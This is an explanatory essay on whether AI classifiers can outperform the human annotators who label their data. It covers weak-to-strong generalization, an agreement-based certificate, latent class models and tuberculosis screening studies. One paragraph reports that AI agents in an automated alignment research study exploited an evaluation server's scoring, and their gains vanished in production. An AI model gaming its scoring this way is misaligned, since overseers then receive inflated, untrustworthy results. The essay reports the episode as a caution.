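A model can also have knowledge from earlier training on a vast amount of text or images, and may then need the labels mainly to identify the task. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested the extent of this effect with a small model as the teacher and a more capable one as the student. They trained the small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained the capable model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the capable model on correct answers. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student becomes more accurate than its teacher.

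Their measure, performance gap recovered, compares the student's gain with the largest gain it could have made:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (same model trained on correct answers − teacher)

In one experiment, the teacher was AlexNet, an older image classifier that was right on 56.6% of test images. The student was built on a network that had learned from images without labels. It reached 60.7% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% when trained on correct ones, so AlexNet's labels recovered 4.1 of the 7.1 percentage points between the teacher's accuracy and the student's best, or 58%. A larger student reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, a recovery of only 42%. The larger student was more accurate but scored lower because the measure compares each student's improvement over the teacher with the improvement it could have made with correct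 labels.

Most of the experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family:

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes/no questions about language, ethics and common sense | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
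| Best first move in chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest teachers, above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the previous one's labels |
| Which of two chatbot replies people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Training the student on the text of the replies first, which added 10 to 20 points |

Students beat their teachers in almost every combination, but usually fell well short of what they could do when trained on correct answers. The results were worst on the task most like ordinary human supervision, where the "correct" answers were themselves people's stated preferences.

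Burns and colleagues also compared random and consistent errors directly. In one experiment, the teacher used only part of the information available to the student, so the student could reproduce all of the teacher's mistakes, and it barely improved on the teacher. When the researchers instead used labels that were equally accurate but wrong at random, the student became substantially more accurate than the labels. In a more extreme version, they added the teacher's answer to every question so that the student could easily copy it, and the share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

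In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues warn against relying on this, because future models that have learned from human writing may be very good at predicting what people would say.

Student models often improved at first, then got worse with more training as they began to learn the teacher's errors. On the yes/no questions, stopping at the best point would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points, but finding that point required the correct answers. When the researchers chose the stopping point by agreement with the teacher's labels, they got only about a third of that benefit.

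### Replications and failures since 2025

Later studies, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), use the same set-up and measure. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods on a pair of small open models and recovered 23% of the gap. AI agents based on the company's model, Claude, then worked on the problem for another five days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

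That figure calls for caution. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the agents had access to a server that evaluated their attempts. According to its headline, the gains "vanished in production". If a developer can consult an answer key repeatedly, the key gradually becomes part of the training. Anthropic says that the agents exploited the scoring in ways it hadn't anticipated, and that the main difficulty now is to design measures that agents can't overfit.

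*Trust Functions* (2026) describes a separate network that predicts from the teacher's internal activity whether each label is correct. The paper reports that on questions of general knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students trained only on labels predicted to be correct matched and sometimes exceeded students trained on correct answers. Burns and colleagues had tried a simpler filter, keeping the labels about which the teacher was most confident, but it helped only when the labels were very poor. However, learning to recognize wrong labels normally requires some cases with known answers, which a hospital with only its panel's readings doesn't have.

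*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves that a student can surpass its teacher if its earlier training has brought it close enough to a good solution. The student then improves until the noise in the teacher's labels stops it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, for some kinds of prediction and under certain assumptions, the student outperforms the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. Without those assumptions, their disagreement doesn't show which of them is right, and the same is true of an AI system and its expert panel.

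Memorization also remains a problem. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained language models by rewarding their answers, and made some of the rewards unreliable. Models whose training reward rose slowly also improved on new problems, while those whose reward quickly reached its maximum had memorized the training problems. One small model failed under every kind of weak supervision unless the researchers first trained it on worked reasoning and on more text from the subject.

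A more capable model can still share a weaker model's weaknesses. *CritICL* (2026) sorted language models' mistakes into types and found that a small model and one almost 50 times its size, from the same family, shared seven of their ten most common types. The two models didn't necessarily fail on the same questions, but the result makes it risky to assume that a stronger model's errors are independent of a weaker one's.

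### From beating a teacher to beating a panel

By averaging, a diagnostic system that learns from many readers can approach the majority vote of a very large panel. If readers are 80% accurate and share half of their errors, as in the earlier table, a majority of three is right in 86.9% of cases and a very large panel in 90%. A system trained on many such readers could beat a panel of three by about three points through averaging alone. To exceed 90%, it would have to overcome mistakes that all the readers make, which would take knowledge from another source. The weak-to-strong experiments suggest that this is possible, but the gain shrank or disappeared when the teacher's mistakes were easy to copy.

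These experiments make it plausible that some medical systems are more accurate than the clinicians who labeled their training data. The researchers could show that a model had outperformed its training data only because they had a separate answer key, such as the original digit labels or the results of chess games. If Guan and colleagues had used labels that were wrong half the time for testing as well as training, their network would have matched only about 49% of the test labels, even though it read 97.7% of the digits correctly.

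## A mathematical test for superhuman accuracy that uses only human labels

Researchers usually need a separate answer key to show that a model is more accurate than human annotators, the people who label data. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proposes a test that works without one. It measures how often annotators agree with one another and how often the model agrees with their combined answer. Under two assumptions, the first measurement gives an upper bound on the average annotator's true accuracy, and the second gives a lower bound on the model's. If the model's lower bound is higher than the annotators' upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

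### A ceiling for the annotators

Two annotators who are both right about a case must have given the same answer. They therefore agree at least as often as they are both right, so annotators who rarely agree can't all be accurate.

To turn this into a bound, let aᵢ be annotator i's answer, y the true answer, and P the probability over cases. The first assumption is that annotators tend to be right on the same cases, or at least don't tend to be right on different ones:

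P(aᵢ = y | aⱼ = y) ≥ P(aᵢ = y)

This is plausible, because a case that is easy for one person is usually easy for others. It follows that the probability of two annotators both being right is at least the product of their accuracies, and so

P(aᵢ = aⱼ) ≥ P(aᵢ = y) × P(aⱼ = y)

Averaging the right-hand side over every pairing of the K annotators gives the square of their average accuracy. Taking the square root of both sides gives the first theorem:

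average annotator's true accuracy ≤ U = √[(1/K²) × sum of P(aᵢ = aⱼ) over all i and j]

The sum includes each annotator's agreement with themselves, which is always perfect. This makes the ceiling higher than it needs to be, especially on a small panel. Xu and colleagues therefore also use an approximation, the square root of the average agreement between different annotators. The two figures converge as the number of annotators grows.

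On a small panel, the approximation can be lower than the annotators' average accuracy. For example, a perfect reader and a coin flipper agree on half of all yes/no questions, so the approximation is √0.5, or 0.707, but their average accuracy is 0.75. The theoretical bound of 0.866 still holds. The approximation also holds if all the annotators are equally accurate, because the proof then works without the self-pairings.

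Shared errors among the annotators raise the ceiling. If three readers are each right on 80% of yes/no questions and their errors are independent, any two of them agree in 68% of cases, and the approximate ceiling is 0.825. If half of each reader's errors are shared by all three, any two agree in 82% of cases and the approximate ceiling rises to 0.907, although the readers are no more accurate. Shared errors can therefore only make the first half of the test harder for a model to pass.

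Inferring accuracy from agreement is a much older idea. In *Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement*, Uebersax (1989) described methods for yes/no ratings that give either a direct estimate of accuracy or an upper bound on it, depending on how the ratings come about. Xu and colleagues added a comparison between such a bound and one for a model's accuracy.

### A floor for the model

Now let m be the model's answer and g the panel's combined answer, such as a majority vote. The second assumption concerns the cases that the panel gets wrong. On those cases, the model must be at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong answer w:

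P(m = y | g ≠ y) ≥ P(m = w | g ≠ y)

The second theorem is that the model's agreement score is then no higher than its true accuracy:

L = P(m = g) ≤ P(m = y)

When the panel is right, the model matches it only by also being right. When the panel is wrong, the model matches it only by giving the same wrong answer, which by assumption is no more likely than giving the right one. Across all cases, therefore, the model matches the panel at most as often as it is right.

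If the assumption holds, the lower bound on the model's accuracy is valid however many mistakes the panel makes, though a more accurate panel brings the bound closer to the model's true accuracy. The ordinary benchmark score, which treats the panel's labels as correct, is then a conservative estimate of the model's accuracy.

### A worked certification

Suppose three readers agree pairwise in 85% of cases. Including each reader's perfect agreement with themselves, average agreement is (3 × 1 + 6 × 0.85) ÷ 9 = 0.90, so the theoretical ceiling is √0.90, or 0.949. The approximation is √0.85, or 0.922. A model that agrees with the readers' majority vote in 95% of cases exceeds both.

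These shares come from a sample, however, so both bounds need some allowance for chance. Xu and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which says that a share counted in N independent cases will overshoot the true share by s or more with a probability of at most exp(−2Ns²). The same limit applies to undershooting. They choose an allowance sᵤ for the ceiling and sₗ for the floor that together use up the whole gap:

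L − sₗ = √(U² + sᵤ)

confidence = 1 − exp(−2Nsᵤ²) − exp(−2Nsₗ²)

Their simpler, heuristic method sets sᵤ to half the gap between L and U. With the approximation as U, the gap is 0.028, so sᵤ is 0.014 and sₗ is 0.0205. With 1,000 cases, the two exponential terms are 0.67 and 0.43, which add up to more than 1 and so leave no positive confidence. With 10,000 cases, they are about 0.02 and 0.0002, and the confidence is 0.98.

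Xu and colleagues also describe a method that searches for a better division of the gap. In this example, the best division gives a confidence of about 0.08 with 1,000 cases and 0.997 with 10,000. The choice of ceiling affects the result far more than the choice of division. The model's lead over the theoretical bound of 0.949 is only 0.0013, so a confidence of 0.95 would take more than two million cases.

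### What the experiments tested

Xu and colleagues first tried the method on two tasks with known answers. They generated 100 images for each task, with 20 to 40 colored shapes per image. Ten people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, picked the most common of three colors in one task and the most common of five shapes in the other. The average annotator was right about color 83.6% of the time and about shape 54.2% of the time. The models were object detectors that found and counted the shapes in each image. A strong version trained on 512 generated images and a weak one on 128.

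Both assumptions held. When one annotator was right, another was right 85.0% of the time on color and 58.6% on shape, slightly more often than usual. On the images where the annotators' combined answer was wrong, both color models were always right, while the strong shape model was right 89.5% of the time and the weak one 57.9%. The floor never exceeded a model's true accuracy. The strong model passed the test once the panel had more than four annotators for color and more than six for shape, while the weak color model had no clear lead even with more than seven annotators.

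They then turned to two text datasets that have no independent answer key. In the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, three annotators judged the sentiment of each sentence, and the two-class test set has 1,821 sentences. In the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, five annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, for 10,000 test pairs. The models date from 2020 or earlier.

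| Task | Model | Agreement score | Theoretical ceiling | Approximate ceiling | Reported confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two classes | BERT-large | 0.949 | 0.960 | 0.939 | Below 0 |
| Sentiment, two classes | StructBERT | 0.971 | 0.960 | 0.939 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment, five classes | RoBERTa with self-explaining layer | 0.591 | 0.790 | 0.660 | None, score too low |
| Language inference | Pretrained Transformer | 0.899 | 0.904 | 0.879 | 0.93 |
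| Language inference | SemBERT | 0.919 | 0.904 | 0.879 | 0.9999 |

StructBERT and SemBERT score above even the theoretical ceiling, but their confidence figures come from the approximate ceiling. With the theoretical ceiling, the same formula gives no confidence for StructBERT and only about 0.71 for SemBERT. The near-certainty about SemBERT therefore depends on an approximation that the theorem guarantees only for a large panel, and this panel had five members.

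### The cases the panel gets wrong

In the version that appeared at a 2023 machine learning conference, Xu and colleagues call the second assumption "rather mild" because even random guessing satisfies it. This is true, since a random guesser is equally likely to give any answer. But unlike a random guesser, whose errors are unrelated to the panel's, a model trained on people's labels can learn their habitual mistakes.

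A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so the assumption requires the model to be right in at least half of the cases that the panel gets wrong. This matches the earlier arithmetic, in which an agreement score overstates true accuracy if the system repeats more than half of the panel's errors. For yes/no questions, the second theorem's assumption is therefore equivalent to its conclusion that the agreement score is a floor on true accuracy, and anyone who doubts the conclusion has as much reason to doubt the assumption.

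Xu and colleagues give a yes/no example in which one judge is right in 70% of cases. A second judge is right 80% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when the first is wrong. The second judge's true accuracy is 74% and the two agree in 68% of cases, so their agreement is a valid floor on the second judge's accuracy. If the 60% were 40%, true accuracy would be 68% and agreement 74%, and the floor would fail. The second judge would still be much better than a coin flip overall, so a judge can beat chance overall without beating it in the cases the other judge gets wrong.

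The assumption is easier to meet when there are more than two possible answers, because the model has more ways to be wrong without matching the panel. But the proof depends on how often the model repeats the panel's wrong answers, so extra options help little if the model has learned the panel's habitual mistakes.

The test can also certify a model that is less accurate than the average reader. In the earlier example, hearts look bigger when the patient is lying down. Suppose a fifth of patients are lying down, and each of three readers independently misjudges 80% of those images and gets every other image right. The readers' true accuracy is 84%. A model trained on their labels will again misjudge every patient who is lying down, so its accuracy is 80%.

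Pairs of readers agree in 93.6% of cases, so the approximate ceiling is 96.7% and the theoretical one is 97.8%. The model matches the readers' majority vote in 97.9% of cases, which exceeds both ceilings. With 50,000 cases, the approximate ceiling and the heuristic method give a confidence of 0.97 that the model is better than the average reader, although it is four percentage points worse. More cases would only raise this confidence, because the formula accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that its assumptions are wrong.

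Conversely, a perfect model can fail the test. In the earlier example of three readers who are 80% accurate and share half of their errors, the approximate ceiling is 0.907.

| Model | True accuracy | Agreement with the majority of three | Passes the approximate ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 86.9% | No |
| Makes only the errors that all readers share | 90% | 96.9% | Yes |
| Copies the majority vote | 86.9% | 100% | Yes |

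All three models are better than the average reader, and the test detects this for all but the best one. A bigger panel wouldn't help the test detect the perfect model, because the panel's accuracy would approach 90% at most, which is still below the ceiling.

Copying a vote doesn't even guarantee beating the average reader. In *Deep-learning analysis suggests a facial image signal associated with low muscle mass*, 14 clinicians and medical students judged 51 photographs of patients' faces. Their median balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.49, while their pooled vote scored 0.41. The sample is too small to show that voting lowered accuracy, since the confidence interval for the median runs from 0.40 to 0.57. But a model that reproduced that vote would agree with the panel completely, so it would pass the test on a large enough sample however poor the vote was.

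Xu and colleagues' experiments can't show whether trained models satisfy the second assumption. The color and shape detectors were trained on computer-generated images, so they could not have learned the annotators' mistakes. The language models were trained on human labels, but nobody could check the assumption for them. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some true labels to check it. If a panel is wrong in 5% of cases, 1,000 true labels would include only about 50 panel errors on which to check the model.

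### What a valid certificate leaves open

Even when both assumptions hold, the certificate concerns only the average annotator, not the panel's combined answer. To see the difference in the worked example, suppose that all three readers are equally accurate and make independent errors. *TripScore* (2025), a paper on AI travel planning, uses a formula that converts pairwise agreement into accuracy under these conditions. Agreement on its three-way choices was 71.7%, which implies an annotator accuracy of 83.9%, slightly below the 84.7% that Xu and colleagues' approximation would allow.

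For yes/no questions with 85% agreement, the same formula gives each reader an accuracy of 91.8%. The majority of three would then be right in 98.1% of cases. If the model's errors were also independent, its agreement score of 95% would correspond to a true accuracy of 96.8%. The model would be five percentage points more accurate than the average reader but still less accurate than the panel. A hospital that relies on single readers might want such a model, but the result gives no reason to replace a panel with it.

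A more accurate model is also not necessarily useful when a disease is rare. Suppose 2% of patients are ill, and three readers each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, with independent errors among the sick and among the healthy. Their true accuracy is 94.7%, and the theoretical ceiling is 0.966. A program that calls everyone healthy agrees with their majority vote in 97.5% of cases. Both assumptions hold and the program passes the test. Its true accuracy of 98% is higher than the readers', but it misses every sick patient. A medical version of the test would need separate bounds for sensitivity and specificity, which would require knowing whether the assumptions hold among the sick and the healthy separately.

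The certificate also assumes that each case has one right answer. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes labeling tasks that have several valid interpretations, so disagreement does not necessarily mean error. This concern arises naturally with the sentiment of a sentence. It applies less to whether a bone is broken than to where mild edema begins, for which the radiologists in Duggan and colleagues' study used different thresholds.

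### Later methods with different assumptions

Medical researchers do not appear to have adopted the certificate, and later work has mostly approached the same problem in other ways. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Poor-Supervised Evaluation for SuperLLM via Mutual Consistency*, rank models by how often they agree with an imperfect reference. They prove that the ranking is correct if the number of cases is unlimited, the reference is better than guessing, and its answers are independent of the models' answers. When they used language models as references for one another on mathematics problems, the answers were not independent, because models from the same family tended to give the same ones. A reference chosen at random could even produce a ranking that tended to place worse models above better ones.

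Their remedy is to use all the models, and people where available, as references, giving more weight to those that agree most with the rest and dropping the weakest. Across three kinds of task and 16 models, the resulting scores had an average correlation of 0.98 with scores from correct labels. The scores rank the models but don't show that any of them is better than a person. Weighting by agreement also favors a mistake that most of the references make.

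Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, change what the experts do. Each question has several possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialist. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether that specialist's answer is correct. A cardiologist, for instance, may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. If a question has k options and the model avoids the ruled-out option in a share q of cases, then

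estimated accuracy = (k − 1) × q − (k − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out answer 95% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 85%. A label that rules out one answer gives less information than a label that names the right one, so at that accuracy the method needs about 3.4 times as many labels for the same precision. Yin and colleagues tested the method on several benchmarks, including a medical one.

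The method suits cases that cross specialties because no one has to know the full answer. The specialists must still be right about their own fields, because with four options, each percentage point of error in q moves the estimate by three points. The method helps little when there are only two possible answers, such as whether a chest radiograph shows a nodule, because ruling out one answer is the same as giving the other.

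## Statistical models that treat the truth as unobserved

A latent class model treats each patient's true condition as unobserved, or latent, so it does not use a reference standard. It treats the AI system and every panel member as fallible judges and estimates each one's sensitivity and specificity, along with the share of patients who are ill.

In their 2019 review of 209 articles, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues sort the alternatives by the information researchers have. If researchers know the truth for some patients, they can adjust for the rest, and if they know the reference's error rates, they can correct for them. If they have only several imperfect tests, they can convene a panel, combine the tests by a fixed rule, re-examine the cases where tests disagree, or fit a latent class model. The first three produce a reference answer for each case and score the new test against it. A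 latent class model evaluates all the tests at once, so the AI's answers help determine what counts as the truth.

### Three judges and eight patterns

Suppose an AI system and two readers each decide whether a disease is present. Their answers can form eight patterns. The proportions of cases with each pattern must add up to 100%, so the data provide seven independent values. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence and each judge's sensitivity and specificity.

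The model connects the two by assuming conditional independence. Among patients who are ill, one judge's mistake makes another's no more or less likely, and the same holds among patients who are healthy. The share of patients whom the first two judges call ill and the third calls healthy is then

p × s₁ × s₂ × (1 − s₃) + (1 − p) × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × c₃

where p is the prevalence, s a judge's sensitivity and c a judge's specificity. Each of the eight patterns has an equation like this.

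Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to solve such equations for observers who contribute to a patient's record. Their procedure starts with a guess about who is ill and uses it to estimate the observers' error rates. It then alternates between calculating each patient's chance of being ill from the error rates and recalculating the error rates from those chances.

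Here is an example with 2,000 patients:

| AI's answer | Readers' answers | Patients | Majority vote | Chance of illness, first round | Chance of illness, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Both present | 450 | Present | 99% | 98% |
| Present | Split | 420 | Present | 87% | 90% |
| Present | Both absent | 130 | Absent | 32% | 62% |
| Absent | Both present | 130 | Present | 68% | 38% |
| Absent | Split | 420 | Absent | 13% | 10% |
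| Absent | Both absent | 450 | Absent | 1% | 2% |

The first guess is the majority vote, which labels 1,000 patients as ill. The AI flagged 870 of them and each reader flagged 790, so the first estimates of sensitivity are 87% and 79%. The first estimates of specificity are also 87% and 79%, because the example is symmetrical.

Only the AI flagged 130 of the patients. If a patient is ill, this pattern means the AI was right and both readers were wrong, which has a probability of 0.87 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.038. If the patient is healthy, the pattern has a probability of 0.13 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.081. Half of all patients are ill on the current estimate, so each of the 130 has a probability of 0.038 ÷ (0.038 + 0.081), or about 32%, of being ill.

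The second step counts patients in fractions. The AI flagged the equivalent of 445 ill patients in the first row, 365 in the second and 42 in the third, for a total of 852 out of 1,000. Its estimated sensitivity falls to 85.2%, and the readers' falls to 74.4%.

Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". After ten rounds, the estimates are 87.6% for the AI and 71.0% for each reader, and they eventually settle at 90% and 70%. From the seventh round on, the AI's single vote outweighs the two readers' votes combined.

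The evidence for this is that the AI agrees with each reader in 66% of cases, while the readers agree with each other in only 58%. If errors are independent, whichever of the three agrees most with the others must be the most accurate. On these estimates, the majority vote of the AI and the two readers is right in 86.8% of cases, so the model ranks the AI above that vote as well as above each reader, which an agreement score could never do.

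The same counts would fit if every judge were usually wrong and the labels "ill" and "healthy" were swapped. Researchers rule this out by assuming the judges do better than chance. For questions with more than two answers, the model needs a table for each judge that gives the probability of each answer under each true condition, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes.

### Two judges and two populations

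With only two judges, the data provide three independent numbers, too few to determine the model's five unknowns. If one reader is dropped from the example, the AI and the remaining reader each flag half the patients and agree in 66% of cases. The AI could be 90% accurate and the reader 70%, or the other way round, or both could be 78.3% accurate. *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens* reports this problem with two laboratory tests for wound infections. The estimates depended on where the calculation started, and the researchers discarded them.

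In 1980, the statisticians Hui and Walter showed that adding a second group of patients with a different prevalence can solve this. Two groups provide six free numbers, and if each judge is equally accurate in both groups, there are six unknowns: two prevalences, two sensitivities and two specificities. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies the method to software classifiers.

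Suppose the AI and the reader also examine a group in which 10% of patients are ill. If the AI is 90% accurate and the reader 70%, the AI flags 18% of this group and the reader flags 34%. If their accuracies are reversed, the AI flags 34% and the reader 18%. If both are 78.3% accurate, each flags 27.4%. The share of patients flagged changes more with prevalence for the more accurate judge.

The weakest assumption is that accuracy stays constant across groups. *A fluorescent bead-based multiplex assay for the detection of Brucella sp* compared blood samples from two groups of dogs. Vets were testing the first group because of symptoms or before breeding, while the second group was bound for export and usually had no symptoms. An infection may be easier to detect in a dog that is visibly sick. An AI system's accuracy could likewise differ between a hospital and a screening program.

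### A shared blind spot

Conditional independence is harder to defend when judges look at the same image. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 have a lung tumor. In 60 of those 200, the heart hides the tumor on a frontal X-ray. An AI system and readers A and B see only the frontal image. Each flags 90% of the patients with visible tumors and 5% of everyone else, including those with hidden tumors. Reader C also sees a side view, and correctly classifies 95% of the patients with tumors and 95% of those without.

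A latent class model that assumes independence gives these results:

| | True value | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 14% |
| Sensitivity of the AI, A and B | 64.5% | 90% |
| Specificity of the AI, A and B | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy of the AI, A and B | 88.9% | 94.3% |
| Sensitivity of C | 95% | 95% |
| Specificity of C | 95% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of C | 95% | 89.6% |

The model has estimated who has a visible tumor, because that explains the agreement among three of the four judges. Reader C finds 57 of the 60 hidden tumors, but the model counts all 57 as false alarms and therefore ranks C, the best judge, last. If instead the AI detected the hidden tumors and C tended to miss them as the other readers do, the model would rank the AI below the readers it outperformed.

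Four judges provide 15 free numbers for estimating nine unknowns, so researchers can test how well the model fits. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) describes two checks. One compares the predicted frequency of each pattern with the observed frequency, and the other refits the model with different sets of three or more judges to see whether the results change. The wrong model passes both here, apart from chance variation, because the four judges' errors are independent once we know whether a tumor is visible. According to the paper, passing such a check doesn't establish conditional independence. With three judges, researchers can't test the fit because estimating the seven unknowns uses all seven free numbers.

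### A weaker AI with identical data

Shared errors can also make an AI look better than the panel when it is worse. The table of 2,000 patients fits an AI that is 90% accurate and makes independent errors. It fits equally well if the readers are still 70% accurate and independent of each other, but the AI tends to fail on the cases they fail on:

| | Cases | AI right, independent errors | AI right, shared errors |
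|---|---|---|---|
| Both readers right | 980 | 882 | 784 |
| One reader right | 840 | 756 | 588 |
| Both readers wrong | 180 | 162 | 64 |
| AI's accuracy | | 90% | 71.8% |
| Accuracy of the three-way majority | | 86.8% | 78.4% |

If the mistakes are spread evenly over ill and healthy patients, both versions produce the same eight counts. Yet the AI is more accurate than the majority vote in the first version and almost seven points less accurate in the second. No statistical test of these answers can distinguish the two versions, however many patients the study includes. One might expect the second version when a system has learned readers' habits from their labels.

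Adding more judges reduces this freedom but doesn't eliminate it. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different dependence structures gave different sensitivities and specificities for the same tests, even though each model fitted well. A latent class model can therefore rank an AI above its whole panel, but the ranking depends on an assumption about shared errors that may not be testable with the data.

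### Remedies for dependent errors

The usual remedy is to add terms that allow the errors of chosen judges to be correlated. Yes-or-no verdicts from five judges provide 31 free numbers, and the model has 11 unknowns if the judges' errors are independent. Allowing correlation between every pair of judges, separately among the ill and the healthy, adds 20 more unknowns. That brings the total to 31, which leaves no data to test the model with.

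Researchers therefore usually choose the pairs by judgment. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* first treated four ways of finding pneumonia in patients' records as independent, then allowed dependence between selected pairs, such as diagnosis codes and radiology. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, evaluated an approach for cases where the dependent pairs are unknown. They included many possible dependence terms and used shrinkage priors, which pull each term toward zero unless the data support it. The data still can't distinguish between two explanations that fit equally well.

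GLAD, another version of the model, adds a difficulty level for each case, so that all the judges can do worse on a blurred image. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formula, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the judge's ability multiplied by how easy the case is. This helps with images that leave everyone guessing, but if an image misleads almost everyone in the same direction, the model still treats it as an easy case with the opposite answer.

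Researchers can fill the gap with prior information by using a Bayesian model. They specify in advance which values are plausible, for example from earlier studies of a test's specificity, and then update those values using the data. When the data can't distinguish between two explanations, the result depends on the prior. That is reasonable if the prior comes from solid evidence about the test, but researchers have rarely measured an AI system's tendency to share errors with a particular panel.

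More varied judges address the cause of the problem. In the tumor example, adding a fourth reader of the frontal X-ray would only strengthen the support for the wrong answer. Replacing reader B with a laboratory test would leave two judges that respond to visible tumors and two that respond to all tumors. No model that assumes independent errors would then fit exactly, so a large enough study would reveal the problem.

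### Radiologists and AI in tuberculosis screening

*Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* (Keter, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) applied a model that treats true tuberculosis status as unobserved to results from 4,976 people in a rural district of South Africa. The model combined reported symptoms, two laboratory tests of sputum (a molecular test called Xpert Ultra and a bacterial culture), and three readings of the same chest X-rays, one by a radiologist with more than 35 years of experience and two by different versions of an AI system called CAD4TB.

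When the model assumed independent errors, it estimated that 18.6% of these people had tuberculosis. Keter and colleagues could tell this was unrealistic because they had other evidence about how common the disease was. Only about 1% of the people tested had a positive culture. Allowing correlated errors only among people with the disease did not fix the estimate, but it fell to 1.1% when the model also allowed the errors from symptoms, the radiologist and the AI to be correlated among people without the disease. Radiologists and software can both mistake old tuberculosis scars and other lung diseases for active tuberculosis, so the first model had probably identified people with abnormal lungs.

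Keter, Vanobberghen and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous alleviation of verification and reference standard biases*, extended the model to 9,869 people from the same program, about half of whom had no sputum results. It included a newer version of CAD4TB, allowed the radiologist and the AI to make shared errors, and used prior information that tuberculosis was rare and that the laboratory tests almost never gave false positives. One analysis, which allowed untested people to differ from tested ones, put the prevalence at 0.7% and gave these estimates, with 95% credible intervals (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right):

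| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, any abnormality | 83.6% (71.1–93.4) | 80.6% (79.8–81.4) |
| CAD4TB version 7 | 89.0% (78.5–96.8) | 64.8% (63.8–65.7) |
| Xpert Ultra | 61.6% (41.3–77.2) | 100% (99.9–100) |
| Culture | 65.9% (45.4–80.5) | 99.8% (99.7–99.9) |

The AI may have detected more cases than the radiologist, but the intervals overlap widely. It certainly raised more false alarms, roughly 1,500 more in a population of this size. The researchers had set its threshold low enough to catch at least 90% of the cases that the laboratory tests found, so these figures apply only to that threshold. The comparison is also with one radiologist, not a panel.

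The estimates depended a good deal on how the analysis handled the untested people. When the researchers assumed that all of them would have tested negative, the estimated sensitivities rose to 91.8% for the radiologist and 96.9% for the AI. Under the same assumption, treating the two laboratory tests together as a perfect reference standard gave sensitivities of 82.2% and 89.9%. Keter and colleagues also checked the method on simulated patients whose true condition they knew. The latent class estimates came closer to the true sensitivities of the X-ray readings than the estimates based on the laboratory reference standard did. However, the fitted model allowed for the same dependences that the researchers had built into the simulation, so this result doesn't show how the method performs when researchers choose the wrong dependences.

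An earlier study of tuberculosis screening in Kenya, *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening*, applied a latent class model to 61,848 X-rays. At a threshold that gave 95% sensitivity, version 6 of CAD4TB had a specificity of 83.3%, far above the South African figure for version 7. The populations and statistical models also differ, so the two results can't show which version is better.

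The laboratory tests gave the South African model evidence that did not depend on the appearance of a lung, because they detect bacteria in sputum. Many evaluations of diagnostic AI lack such independent evidence. *Accuracy of an AI-based automated plate reading mobile application* treated an AI's and people's readings of bacterial cultures from cows' milk as independent. *The Performance of a Deep Learning-Based Automatic Measurement Model* used a consensus from Dawid and Skene's method as its reference standard for an enlarged heart, and the AI matched it in 90.0% of cases, compared with 91.6% for five radiologists. Any mistake that the readers share remains in such a consensus. Finding it requires outside evidence, such as the pathology results that researchers have used to check a latent class standard for lung nodules.

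## Reader studies that leave one expert out of the consensus

In a reader study, an AI system and several clinicians judge the same cases, and researchers score all of them against a reference standard. Often the clinicians also supply that standard by voting, so each clinician, unlike the AI system, helps decide which answers count as correct.

Suppose three readers are each right in 80% of cases on a yes/no question, and their errors are independent. A reader disagrees with the majority vote only when both of the others give the opposite answer. This happens in 16% of cases, so each reader agrees with the majority in 84%. The majority is right in 89.6% of cases, so a fourth reader who is equally accurate but has no vote agrees with it in only 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 73.8%. The ten-point difference comes entirely from belonging to the panel. An AI system outside the panel would need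 a true accuracy of about 93% to agree with the majority as often as the panel members do.

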